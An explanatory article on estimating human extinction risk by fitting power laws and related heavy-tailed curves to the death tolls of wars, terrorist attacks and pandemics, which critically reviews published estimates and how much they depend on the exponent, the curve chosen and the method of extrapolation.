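# Estimating extinction risk from the death tolls of past wars, attacks and pandemics

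## Power-law tails and the argument built on them

Most wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics kill few people, and a handful account for most of the deaths. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event in the database. Since Lewis Fry Richardson's early statistical work on the sizes of wars, researchers have noticed that events become rarer as their death tolls rise, in a fairly regular pattern close to a curve called a power law.

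Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot estimate the probability of extinction from its past frequency. Some instead fit a power-law curve to the death tolls of recorded events, extend it past the largest toll to about eight billion deaths, and read off the probability there.

### Thin tails, heavy tails and power laws

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. Human height has a thin tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that 180 cm is a useful summary of the height of American men, because even the most extreme heights are within a factor of about two of it. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but that figure is nearly useless as a summary because so many people live in places several orders of magnitude larger.

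Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the same contrast with pairs of people. If two people's heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people's wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is that one of them owns nearly all of it. Heavy-tailed death tolls behave like wealth, so if two wars killed 20 million people between them, one war probably caused almost all of the deaths.

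The survival function makes this exact. It gives the probability that an event is at least as large as a given size x. For a power law it has the form

P(X above x) = (x / threshold)^−α

where the threshold is the smallest event size from which researchers fit the power law, and α is the tail exponent. Multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the probability by the same factor. With α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about 3.2, and it does so between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths just as it does between 100 million and a billion. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Nothing like this holds for a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height. By Taleb's figures, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740, and for six standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion. The next doubling cuts the probability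 by a far larger factor again.

Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the formula needs a threshold. War data often have a separate threshold of their own. The Correlates of War database, a standard catalogue, includes only conflicts with more than 1,000 battle deaths, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University.

When α is 1 or less, a power law without an upper limit has an infinite mean. With α = 0.5, as before, events ten times as large are only 3.2 times rarer, so events between one and ten million deaths add 3.2 times as much to the expected toll as events between 100,000 and one million. Each further tenfold band adds 3.2 times as much as the one before it, so the sum grows without limit. The average of any actual sample is finite, but it doesn't settle as more events are added, because it drifts for a while and then jumps when the next giant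 event occurs.

Even when α is somewhat above 1, the sample mean is of little practical use. Taleb calculates that when α is about 1.13, it takes at least a hundred billion observations to estimate the mean as precisely as 30 observations would under a normal distribution. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that a long period with only small wars, or none, can therefore look like a trend toward peace when the underlying process has not changed.

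Death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, so their true mean must be finite. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) handle this limit with a transformation they call the dual distribution.

### Three ways of reporting one exponent

Papers in this field report the tail exponent in three forms, and confusing them leads to wrong results. Some give α, the exponent of the survival function. Others give the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area over an interval is the probability of a value in that interval. The density exponent is α + 1, because integrating the density from x to infinity lowers the exponent by one. Work in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, usually gives the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α.

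Clauset and colleagues use the density form. They report 1.7 for the intensity of wars and 2.4 for the severity of terrorist attacks:

| Data set | Density exponent (α + 1) | Tail exponent α | Shape parameter ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

The war exponent is therefore low enough to imply an infinite mean, but the terrorism exponent is not. Using 1.7 as α to extrapolate from 1,000 deaths to eight billion would give a probability eight million times too small.

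### How researchers fit a tail

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the survival function of a power law is a straight line with slope −α. For about a century, the usual method was to plot the data this way, see whether the points looked straight, and fit a least-squares line to them. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* says the results of such graphical fits can be "grossly erroneous". Clauset and colleagues tested the approach on 10,000 artificial data points with a true α of 1.5. A least-squares line through the log-log histogram gave an α of 0.5 or lower, which would imply an infinite mean when the true mean is finite, and the error margins did not reveal the mistake.

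A straight line on a log-log plot is also weak evidence for any one type of distribution. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 points from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. The curves would diverge at the far end, but each point there rests on only one or two events.

Their alternative has four steps.

1. *Choose the threshold.* If it is too low, the fit takes in small events that follow some other pattern, which biases α. If it is too high, it throws away good data. Clauset and colleagues try many candidates and keep the one that minimises the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one.

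2. *Estimate α by maximum likelihood*, meaning the value under which the observed data would have been most probable. The calculation is short. Divide the size of each event above the threshold by the threshold, take natural logarithms, and average them; α is one divided by that average. For n events the standard error is about α/√n, so 100 events and an α of 0.5 leave an uncertainty of 0.05 either way, before any doubt about the threshold.

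3. *Test the fit.* The researcher generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one, and counts how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs. If no more than a tenth do, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. Both of their conflict data sets pass, with shares of 0.20 for wars and 0.68 for terrorism. Passing is a weak result in small samples, though. In their simulations with 100 points or fewer, data from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed as well, and the war data contain only 70 events above the threshold.

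4. *Compare rival distributions.* A likelihood ratio test measures how much more probable the data are under one curve than under another, and whether the difference exceeds what chance would produce. It can end without a verdict. For wars it rules out the exponential, a thin-tailed curve, but cannot separate the power law from the lognormal. For terrorism it cannot separate those two either.

The lognormal is the most important alternative to the power law. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Over the observed range a lognormal can look like a power law, but on log-log axes it curves slowly downward, so it falls faster beyond that range.

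A power law with α = 0.5 above 1,000 deaths closely resembles a lognormal with a median of one death and a standard deviation of 5.17 in natural logarithms. For events that pass 1,000 deaths, both give a 1 in 100 chance of passing 10 million, and their probabilities of passing any size in between differ by at most about 45 percent. A few dozen wars would be too few to distinguish them. Yet the lognormal's probability of passing eight billion deaths is one-sixth of the power law's, and other lognormals that fit almost as well would give a much larger gap. Clauset and colleagues note in a footnote that conclusions from different curves "can differ enormously" when extrapolated far into the tail, even if the data cannot distinguish the curves.

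Clauset and Woodard faced a mild version of this problem with September 11. They removed the attack on New York from the data, refitted the tail to thousands of random resamplings of the remaining events, and estimated the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. A power law with a fixed threshold gave 30 percent. A stretched exponential, which like the lognormal eventually falls faster than a power law, gave 19 percent, and the lognormal gave 11 percent. The estimates differed nearly threefold even though the attack was only six times the size of the next largest event. Clauset and Woodard published them separately because they thought an average would hide how little anyone knows about the shape of the tail.

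A researcher can have reasons to prefer one curve even when the data don't show which fits best. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, argue for giving the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with a published mechanism that would produce the observed frequencies of large attacks.

In extreme value theory, the standard model for sizes above a high threshold is the generalized Pareto distribution, which is more flexible than a power law. The chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale. If ξ is positive, the 1 inside the bracket becomes negligible when y is large, so the tail approaches a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite maximum. A very wide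 range of distributions come to resemble this model above a high enough threshold, so a researcher can use the data to choose among these shapes without knowing the whole distribution.

### How much the answer depends on α

Suppose that death tolls above 1,000 follow a power law exactly, with no upper limit. Eight billion is eight million times the threshold, so the chance that an event with more than 1,000 deaths kills more than eight billion people is 8,000,000^−α. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 50 such events does so.

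| Tail exponent α | Chance per event | One event in | Chance in 50 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 in 1,000 | 580 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 2,800 | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 7 in 100,000 | 14,000 | 0.36% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 68,000 | 0.07% |

Each step of 0.1 in α changes the estimated probability of eight billion deaths about fivefold, and the whole table spans a factor of more than a hundred. Exponents that differ by this much are hard to distinguish in practice. For their war data, Clauset and colleagues estimate α at 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2, which allows for doubt about the threshold. They measured deaths relative to the populations of the warring countries, so the estimate does not transfer exactly to raw death tolls, but the margin still shows the difficulty. Moving α from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability at eight billion by a factor of nearly 600, but lowers the probability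 of passing 10,000 deaths by a factor of only 2.5. Most of the events are in the smaller sizes, so researchers have to distinguish the exponents almost entirely from differences of about 2.5 times.

### The extrapolation argument

Getting from a fitted tail to a probability of extinction takes more than the curve. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply the reasoning to biological weapons, and its general form has four premises:

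1. Recorded death tolls follow a power law above some threshold.
2. The same power law continues past the largest recorded event, up to the world's population.
3. The rate of events and the distribution of their sizes stay the same in future. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity.
4. A known share of the events that kill nearly everyone end in extinction, because the survivors are too few or too scattered to recover.

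If all four hold, the annual risk of extinction is the number of events per year, times the chance that an event kills nearly everyone, times the share of such events from which humanity does not recover. If an event kills more than 1,000 people once every two years, α is 0.5, a near-total toll is set at eight billion deaths, and humanity fails to recover from one in ten events of that size, the annual risk is about 1 in 57,000.

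## Extinction estimates from the death tolls of attacks and wars

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated separately for the use of biological weapons in terrorist attacks and in war. They called the method "naive" and assumed that extinction becomes possible at five billion deaths, instead of eight billion.

For attacks, they used an α of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually end in extinction as society broke down. Multiplying the three numbers gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^−6 a year, or about 1 in 700,000.

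For wars, they used an α of 0.41, which gives a war a (5 billion)^−0.41, or 0.0001, chance of killing more than five billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of wars that large, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 5 × 10^−7 a year, or about 1 in 2 million.

They also estimated the risk in two other ways:

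| Method | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 5 × 10^−6 to 2 × 10^−4 |
| Risk assessment of laboratory research | 1.6 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−7 |
| Power law, attacks | 1.4 × 10^−6 |
| Power law, wars | 5 × 10^−7 |

The survey was an informal one at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median estimates were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The table spreads those figures over a century, so the lower end of its range concerns natural disease, not weapons. The laboratory estimate starts from a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied this by a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends humanity, a figure they describe as "somewhat arbitrary". The laboratory and power-law results are close, but this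 is weak support for either, since both depend on a guess about how often a catastrophe leads to extinction.

The paper estimated these risks to compare costs. If spending $250 billion on health systems over a century cut the extinction risk by 1%, the cost under the power-law estimates would be $18 to $50 per year of life saved, counting future generations. Discounting future lives at 1% a year raises the cost to between $110,000 and $310,000, which is more than rich countries usually pay for a year of life in ordinary health care. The paper warns that its risk estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

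### Checking the inputs

Both formulas set the threshold at one death, so the rate has to count only events that kill at least one person.

The rate of one attack a year comes from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. Only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and five people died. Counting only that fatal attack in 43 years lowers the estimated extinction risk to about 3 × 10^−8 a year. Because this rate is based on a single event, it is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be five times higher or forty times lower.

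The exponent matters far more. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated an α of 1.4 for terrorist attacks of all kinds, and using that value in the same formula makes five billion deaths about 500 million times less likely. It may be reasonable to treat biological weapons separately, because a disease, unlike a bomb, can spread. But that leaves very little data, and the estimate has to extrapolate from five deaths to five billion.

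The error for wars goes the other way. The exponent comes from Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, who plotted 97 interstate wars from 1820 to 1997 on logarithmic axes and drew a straight line through them. Cederman's line is

log P(S > s) = 1.27 − 0.41 log s

where s is the number of deaths. It reaches a probability of 1 at about 1,250 deaths and would exceed 1 below that, so it can only describe wars larger than this. That fits the source of the data, the Correlates of War catalogue, with its minimum of 1,000 battle deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie kept the slope and dropped the 1.27, which in effect moved the threshold down to a single death. Yet their rate of one war every two years counts only wars big enough for the catalogue.

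Restoring the 1.27 raises the estimated share of wars that kill more than five billion people to about 0.2%, 19 times the paper's figure, and raises the annual risk from biological war to about 1 in 100,000. In the paper, attacks are nearly three times as dangerous as wars, but after both corrections wars are about 300 times as dangerous as attacks. The price of a year of life changes from the paper's range of $18 to $50 to about $2.50 using the war estimate and $760 using the attack estimate.

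The slope of 0.41 is uncertain. Cederman obtained it by least squares on a log-log plot, a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found unreliable. He also fitted a separate list of wars between European great powers from 1495 to 1965 and got a slope of 0.57. Using 0.57 for wars above 1,000 deaths would make five billion deaths about 12 times less likely. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, fitted two databases over several periods and always found an exponent below 1, which supports a low α but doesn't settle its value.

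### War in general

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in *Only the Dead* (2019). By his parameters, 1 war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and 3 in 10,000 would kill eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the second figure implies an annual risk of 1.5 in 10,000, or about 1.2% between 2022 and 2100.

That is nearly 300 times the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie give for war. Most of the gap comes from their two factors of 10%, which together account for a hundredfold difference, rather than from the curves. One factor narrows the question to biological weapons. The other allows for survivors, whereas eight billion deaths count as extinction in the 1.2% estimate. Without these factors, the 1.2% estimate is less than three times theirs, and restoring Cederman's intercept makes theirs the larger.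 Eight billion deaths are about five times as likely on his line as on Braumoeller's, and a difference of 0.1 in α is enough to produce a gap of that size.

The published estimates are therefore closer than they look, at least when they address the same question with the same kind of curve. They also all depend on the curve continuing far beyond the deadliest war on record. In the Correlates of War data, that is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Extinction would take eight billion deaths, 480 times as many. If civilians died in equal numbers, four billion battle deaths would be enough, but with α at 0.5, this lower threshold raises the estimated probability by only about 40%.

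### Whether the largest wars follow the same curve

A power law with α at 0.5 implies that almost a third of the wars that kill at least 800 million people go on to kill eight billion. That is hard to believe, because wars would probably stop well before they had killed everyone. A country that has lost nine-tenths of its people has few soldiers or factories left, and its leaders have little to gain by fighting on.

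Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argue in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals* that the curve already bends within the recorded data, since the largest wars since 1816 fall away from the line that the others follow on a log-log plot. They therefore fitted the deadliest tenth separately and got an α of 0.55 for 13 international wars, 1.09 for 11 civil wars, and 0.74 for all 24 together. They suggest that the curve bends because public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, as happened in Germany between 1916 and 1918, and because the world has a limited number of states, alliances and armies that can take part.

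Both mechanisms are plausible, but the statistical evidence for a bend is weak. With 13 wars, the standard error on 0.55 is about 0.15, so Cederman's 0.41 is within one standard error of it. The risk of an enormous war is not negligible even on the steeper line. Extended to eight billion deaths, Cederman's line predicts one such war every 1,100 years, and Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky's line for international wars predicts one every 5,000. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky also use their lines to estimate maximum sizes, such as 2.3 million deaths for a civil war, but these are only the sizes at which the expected number of wars falls to one, and a longer record would probably contain larger wars.

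The course of fighting within wars provides more detailed evidence that some wars slow down as they grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that changes in intensity during a war are fundamental to why some wars become very large. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they had become very large. This tendency would make the probability of the largest death tolls fall faster than under a power law, at least for civil wars.

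There is also a theoretical case for the power law. Cederman compared wars to avalanches on a sandpile, where each falling grain usually moves little but occasionally sets off a slide of almost any size. He simulated 200 states on a grid. When one state conquered territory, the balance of power shifted for its neighbours, which could set off further wars. When technological change let states project power over longer distances, the simulated wars followed a power law with an α of about 0.55. Without that change, α rose to about 1.3 and the fit got worse.

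This supports treating the power law as more than a convenient curve, but only over about the range of the data. The simulated wars spanned around four orders of magnitude, much like the recorded ones. The dependence on technology is also a reason not to treat α as a constant of human conflict.

The recorded wars can't settle the matter either, because Clauset, Shalizi and Newman could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal in the war data. The same problem is common in other data. Of the many kinds covered in *One law to rule them all?*, a post on the blog Language Log, researchers could rule out the lognormal for only one, and only word frequencies gave good evidence for a power law.

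### Refitting the far tail

Vasco Grilo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, has shown that the estimated extinction risk varies widely with the choice of curve fitted to the data. He measures annual deaths as a share of the world's population, whereas most researchers count deaths per war. A war that killed eight billion people over a century would not cause extinction if births continued, and the world's population grew during both world wars.

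Grilo first took the Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2014, kept the deadliest tenth of years, and fitted 111 types of distribution to them. On the assumption that combatants make up half of all war deaths, he obtained these results:

| Fit | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Power law | 1.2 × 10^−4 |
| Generalized Pareto | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | 6.4 × 10^−14 |
| Mean of the same 100 | 1.3 × 10^−3 |

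The power-law figure is close to the 1.5 in 10,000 that follows from Braumoeller's fit, although Grilo measured war differently. The generalized Pareto gives zero because its fitted curve ends at a death toll below the whole population. Grilo prefers the median because a few extreme curves dominate the mean. More than a hundred of the curves fit almost equally well by his measure, each explaining at least 99.7% of the variance, but their estimates of the annual risk ranged from zero to 15.7%.

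The choice between median and mean changes the estimate by a factor of 20 billion. The curves are rival hypotheses, at most one of which is right, and such hypotheses are usually combined by taking a mean weighted by their credibility. The median ignores how high the high estimates are. But equal weights are also hard to defend, because humanity would almost certainly not have survived two centuries with an extinction risk of 15.7% a year. Removing the curves that imply such high risks would lower the mean, though a power law with even a 1% weight would still contribute about 10^−6.

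Grilo's later analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), uses the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. This time he fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. The estimated annual extinction risk was again about 10^−4 with nearly half of all years included, about 10^−5 with only the years in which conflict killed more than 0.1% of humanity, and 9 × 10^−12 with only the 32 deadliest years. Grilo gives the most weight to the last group because he considers the deadliest years the best guide to even deadlier ones. He also argues that the curve of probability against death toll must bend down at some point, since deaths cannot exceed the population.

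The generalized Pareto, which had given zero for the earlier data, now gave 0.035% a year, or about 1 in 2,900. Grilo considers it a much worse fit than the power law, but its estimate changed so much with the database that the model provides little reassurance.

The figure of 9 × 10^−12 is also weak because a major war lasts several years, so the years are not independent events. The deadliest years in the adjusted data fall in the first half of the 17th century, the period of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so the sample of 32 years could consist largely of one war. In thirty of those years, the death toll was between about 0.6% and 1% of the world's population. The fit is therefore based mostly on death tolls that differ by less than a factor of two, and it is extrapolated to tolls a hundred times larger. Years of similar severity within one long war would produce the kind of steep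 drop that Grilo found.

Grilo's adjustment for incomplete old records makes this worse. It scales up the recorded deaths using rough guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue. This multiplies the toll of the Thirty Years' War more than tenfold, although that war was fought in Europe and the catalogue's gaps are largest elsewhere. Before the adjustment, the deadliest years were those of the two world wars.

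### The chance that the model is wrong

Even with a careful fit, a figure as small as 6 × 10^−14 is the probability of extinction only if the model is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the improbable* (2010) that an overall probability must also include the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the risk in that case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite them in arguing that uncertainty about a very low risk usually makes the risk higher.

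Suppose there is a 1% chance that Grilo's preferred model is wrong, and that the annual risk would then be 1 in 10,000, roughly what the power law gives:

Model right: 0.99 × (6.4 × 10^−14) = 6.3 × 10^−14

Model wrong: 0.01 × 10^−4 = 10^−6

The total is 10^−6, about 16 million times the model's figure. It would be the same to many decimal places if the model had given 10^−20 or zero. The second term would be as small as the first only if one were more than 99.9999999% sure of the model, and no one can be that sure of a curve fitted to a few dozen years of data.

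Both the 1% and the 1 in 10,000 are judgments, so the calculation doesn't show that 10^−6 is a good estimate. Someone who thinks wars always stop short of killing everyone could put a much smaller number in the second line, but they would need an argument about how wars end, because that number can't be derived from the death tolls.

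## Cirillo and Taleb on death tolls limited by the world's population

The low exponents fitted to war death tolls imply an infinite mean, but no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb wanted to account for this limit while keeping the heavy tail in the records.

### The dual distribution

Their method begins by replacing each death toll Y with a stretched value:

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

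Here H is the world's population, L is the smallest toll under study, and the logarithm is natural. When Y is small compared with H, φ(Y) is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches zero and φ(Y) grows without limit. With H at 7.2 billion, the population in 2015, the transformation works like this:

| Deaths | Share of humanity | Stretched value |
|---|---|---|
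| 1 million | 0.01% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 101 million |
| 1.37 billion | 19% | 1.52 billion |
| 3.6 billion | 50% | 5.0 billion |
| 6.48 billion | 90% | 16.6 billion |
| 7.193 billion | 99.9% | 49.7 billion |
| 7.2 billion | 100% | infinite |

The stretched values have no upper limit, so a heavy-tailed curve can describe them without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched values above a threshold. They then reverse the transformation to turn this curve, the dual distribution, into a curve for real death tolls that ends at H.

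The average of that final curve is the shadow mean. It is finite even when the dual distribution has an infinite mean, because every stretched value converts back to a toll below H. It also includes events too rare to have happened yet, which an average of recorded events leaves out.

### Two thousand years of war

For the war study, Cirillo and Taleb compiled 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. They also included some mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao. To compare conflicts across centuries, they scaled each death toll to the population of 2015. For example, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed an estimated 13 million of the world's 240 million people, which is equivalent to about 390 million deaths in 2015.

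The dual data above a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths gave ξ = 1.59 (standard error 0.13), or an α of about 0.63. The rescaled data without the stretching gave almost the same ξ, because no conflict on record came close to the limit. The deadliest by share of population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity.

Cirillo and Taleb estimate the shadow mean for conflicts above the threshold at 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Their published formula and parameters give about 30.5 million, which is still 1.7 times the sample mean. Nearly two-thirds of this lower figure comes from conflicts that would kill more than 19% of humanity. The shadow mean is therefore mostly an extrapolation, though it looks like a corrected average of past wars.

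Old death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much this affects ξ. The figure for the An Lushan rebellion, for example, comes from a fall in the tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors, and the true toll could be a tenth of that. When they let each toll vary between the lowest and highest historical estimates, ξ hardly changed. They also created 100,000 samples by randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them. In another 100,000 samples, drawn from the data with replacement, ξ was 1 or below less than 0.5% of the time.

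These are good reasons to believe that α is below 1 over the recorded range, but they don't test the curve beyond it. They also rely on the historians' list of conflicts. Historians often group decades of separate fighting under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which creates a few enormous events in the distant past. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, but thought any such limit would be arbitrary.

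### What the fit implies about a near-total war

The study estimates how deadly wars are on average and gives no probability of extinction, but its fitted curve implies probabilities for wars that kill nearly everyone. Using the generalized Pareto formula with the fitted scale of about 497,000, a conflict above the threshold has a 1 in 930 chance of killing more than 90% of humanity, which corresponds to a stretched value of 16.6 billion. The chance of killing more than 99.9% is 1 in 1,900.

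Conflicts with more than 500,000 rescaled deaths began every 9.6 years on average. The fitted curve then implies one above the 145,000 threshold about every six years. At that rate, a war would kill over 90% of humanity about once in 5,600 years, an annual risk of 1.8 in 10,000. Braumoeller's fit implies a similar annual risk, 1.5 in 10,000, of a war that kills eight billion people. The records miss many early conflicts, so the true rate of wars and the risk estimate should both be somewhat higher.

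The model gives extinction a probability of exactly zero, because a toll of 7.2 billion corresponds to infinity on the stretched scale. This is not reassuring, because the model treats deaths as a continuous quantity and gives a 1 in 3,900 chance that a conflict leaves less than one person alive.

The shape of the curve near the limit comes from the logarithm in φ, which Cirillo and Taleb chose for convenience. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) points out that infinitely many other transformations are possible and that each would give a different shadow mean. The choice matters even more for near-total wars. One could instead divide each toll by the share of humanity that survives, which also leaves small tolls almost unchanged and sends H to infinity. Or one could leave the tolls as they are and cut the fitted curve off at H. With the same ξ and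 scale, the three methods give:

| Method | Over 90% killed | Over 99.9% killed |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's logarithm | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Division by the surviving share | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Cut-off at the limit | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 875,000 |

The records give little basis for choosing among these methods. The deadliest recorded conflict has a stretched value of 1.5 billion under the logarithm and 1.7 billion under the division, and the two values are closer for every other conflict. Yet the chance of killing 99.9% of humanity varies by a factor of about 470 depending on the method.

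The logarithm gives the most pessimistic estimate of the three because it implies that the last survivors are easy to kill. Under it, a war that has killed 90% of humanity has an even chance of going on to kill 99.9%. Nothing in two thousand years of death tolls supports this, though someone could believe it about a particular kind of war.

### Whether war has declined

Cirillo and Taleb also used their data to dispute the idea that war has become less common or less deadly. They found that large conflicts since 1500 fit a process in which wars begin at random at a constant rate. Over the whole record, conflicts with more than five million deaths (without rescaling) came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, about half of the gaps would last at least sixty years by chance, so the absence of such a war in recent decades is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

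The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, measured by deaths relative to population, has declined. He answered earlier criticism from Taleb by saying that the book described a past decline and that he had not promised it would last.

The data are too sparse to settle the dispute. Halving the rate of five-million-death wars would raise the chance of a sixty-year gap only from 52% to 72%, so a real and important decline would be very hard to detect. Cirillo and Taleb accept at one point that the data favour neither side, but they conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years, which is a stronger claim than their test can support.

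Extrapolating to extinction means assuming a constant rate of wars, which the data fail to reject but do not prove. Cirillo and Taleb also give a reason to doubt that the sizes of wars follow an unchanging distribution. They note that a Roman war could not have spread to Australia or the Americas, whereas a war today could reach everyone. If so, the largest share of the world's population that a war could kill was much smaller in ancient times, and scaling ancient tolls up to today's population does not remove that difference.

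### The same method applied to pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the dual distribution to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. They set H at 7.7 billion and mainly used death tolls without rescaling. For the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.62, or α at 0.62. The shadow mean above that threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

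The shadow mean of 20.1 million looks too low by the paper's own method. The paper gives a scale parameter for epidemics above 200,000 deaths and a formula that converts it into a smaller one for the whole set of epidemics. Only the smaller parameter gives 20.1 million. The larger one gives about 57 million, four times the sample mean.

As in the war study, Cirillo and Taleb do not estimate the probability of extinction, although their abstract calls pandemics a "potentially existential risk". Any estimate based on their fit would be very uncertain, because the standard error of ξ is 0.52. At the fitted value of ξ, 1.62, about 1 in 510 epidemics above the threshold would kill over 90% of humanity. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives a range from 1 in 130 to 1 in 6,900.

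Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied by up to 20%, and ξ was above 1 in all of them. Removing up to seven epidemics at random led to the same conclusion. But resampling the listed epidemics cannot make up for those that nobody recorded, and the gaps in the record are not random. The list has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485.

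### Corral's reanalysis

Álvaro Corral made that objection as part of a broader challenge to the power law. He set out the challenge in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and developed it in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a lognormal fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law passes the same kind of test only above about 33,000 deaths, which leaves 43 epidemics and gives an α of 0.34.

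A power law is a limiting case of a lognormal tail, so the lognormal always fits at least as well. Corral therefore also tested whether the lognormal's improvement in fit was larger than chance would produce. It was, except when he kept only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 364,000 deaths. For those epidemics, the data can't distinguish the two curves.

He also simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal and applied the two graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. One check plots the average amount by which death tolls exceed a threshold as the threshold rises, and the other tracks the share of all deaths that the largest epidemic caused. The simulated data looked just like the real data on both checks, even though a lognormal has a finite mean.

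The exponent also rises with the threshold, as it does when a power law is fitted to lognormal data. Applying the maximum-likelihood formula to the published death tolls gives an α of 0.22 above 1,000 deaths and 0.43 above 364,000, with Corral's 0.34 in between. The rise from 0.34 to 0.43 is about one standard error, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The rise from 0.22 is much too large to be chance, but it could mean that the power law starts at a higher death toll or that many small epidemics are missing from the list.

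Extending each fit to 7.7 billion deaths, without any transformation near the limit, gives these results:

| Fit to the 72 epidemics | Share of epidemics above 7.7 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| Power law above 33,000 deaths (Corral) | 0.85% |
| Power law above 364,000 deaths | 0.42% |
| Generalized Pareto above 200,000 deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.11% |
| Lognormal above 1,000 deaths (Corral) | 0.037% |

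Corral's power law makes a near-total pandemic 23 times as likely as his lognormal does. At one epidemic every ten years, the average in the records from 1485 to 2000, the power law implies one near-total pandemic in about 1,200 years and the lognormal implies one in 27,000. Cirillo and Taleb's curve makes such a pandemic only three times as likely as the lognormal does, and Corral's power law makes it more than seven times as likely as their curve does. The two power laws therefore differ more from each other than Cirillo and Taleb's does from the lognormal.

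Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have published a reply to Corral. Two weeks after his comment, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) repeated in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a response to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, that α for pandemics is below 1. They also suggested why death tolls might follow a power law. An epidemic's death toll grows exponentially, so small differences in its growth rate become huge differences in deaths, and if growth rates follow an exponential distribution, death tolls follow a power law.

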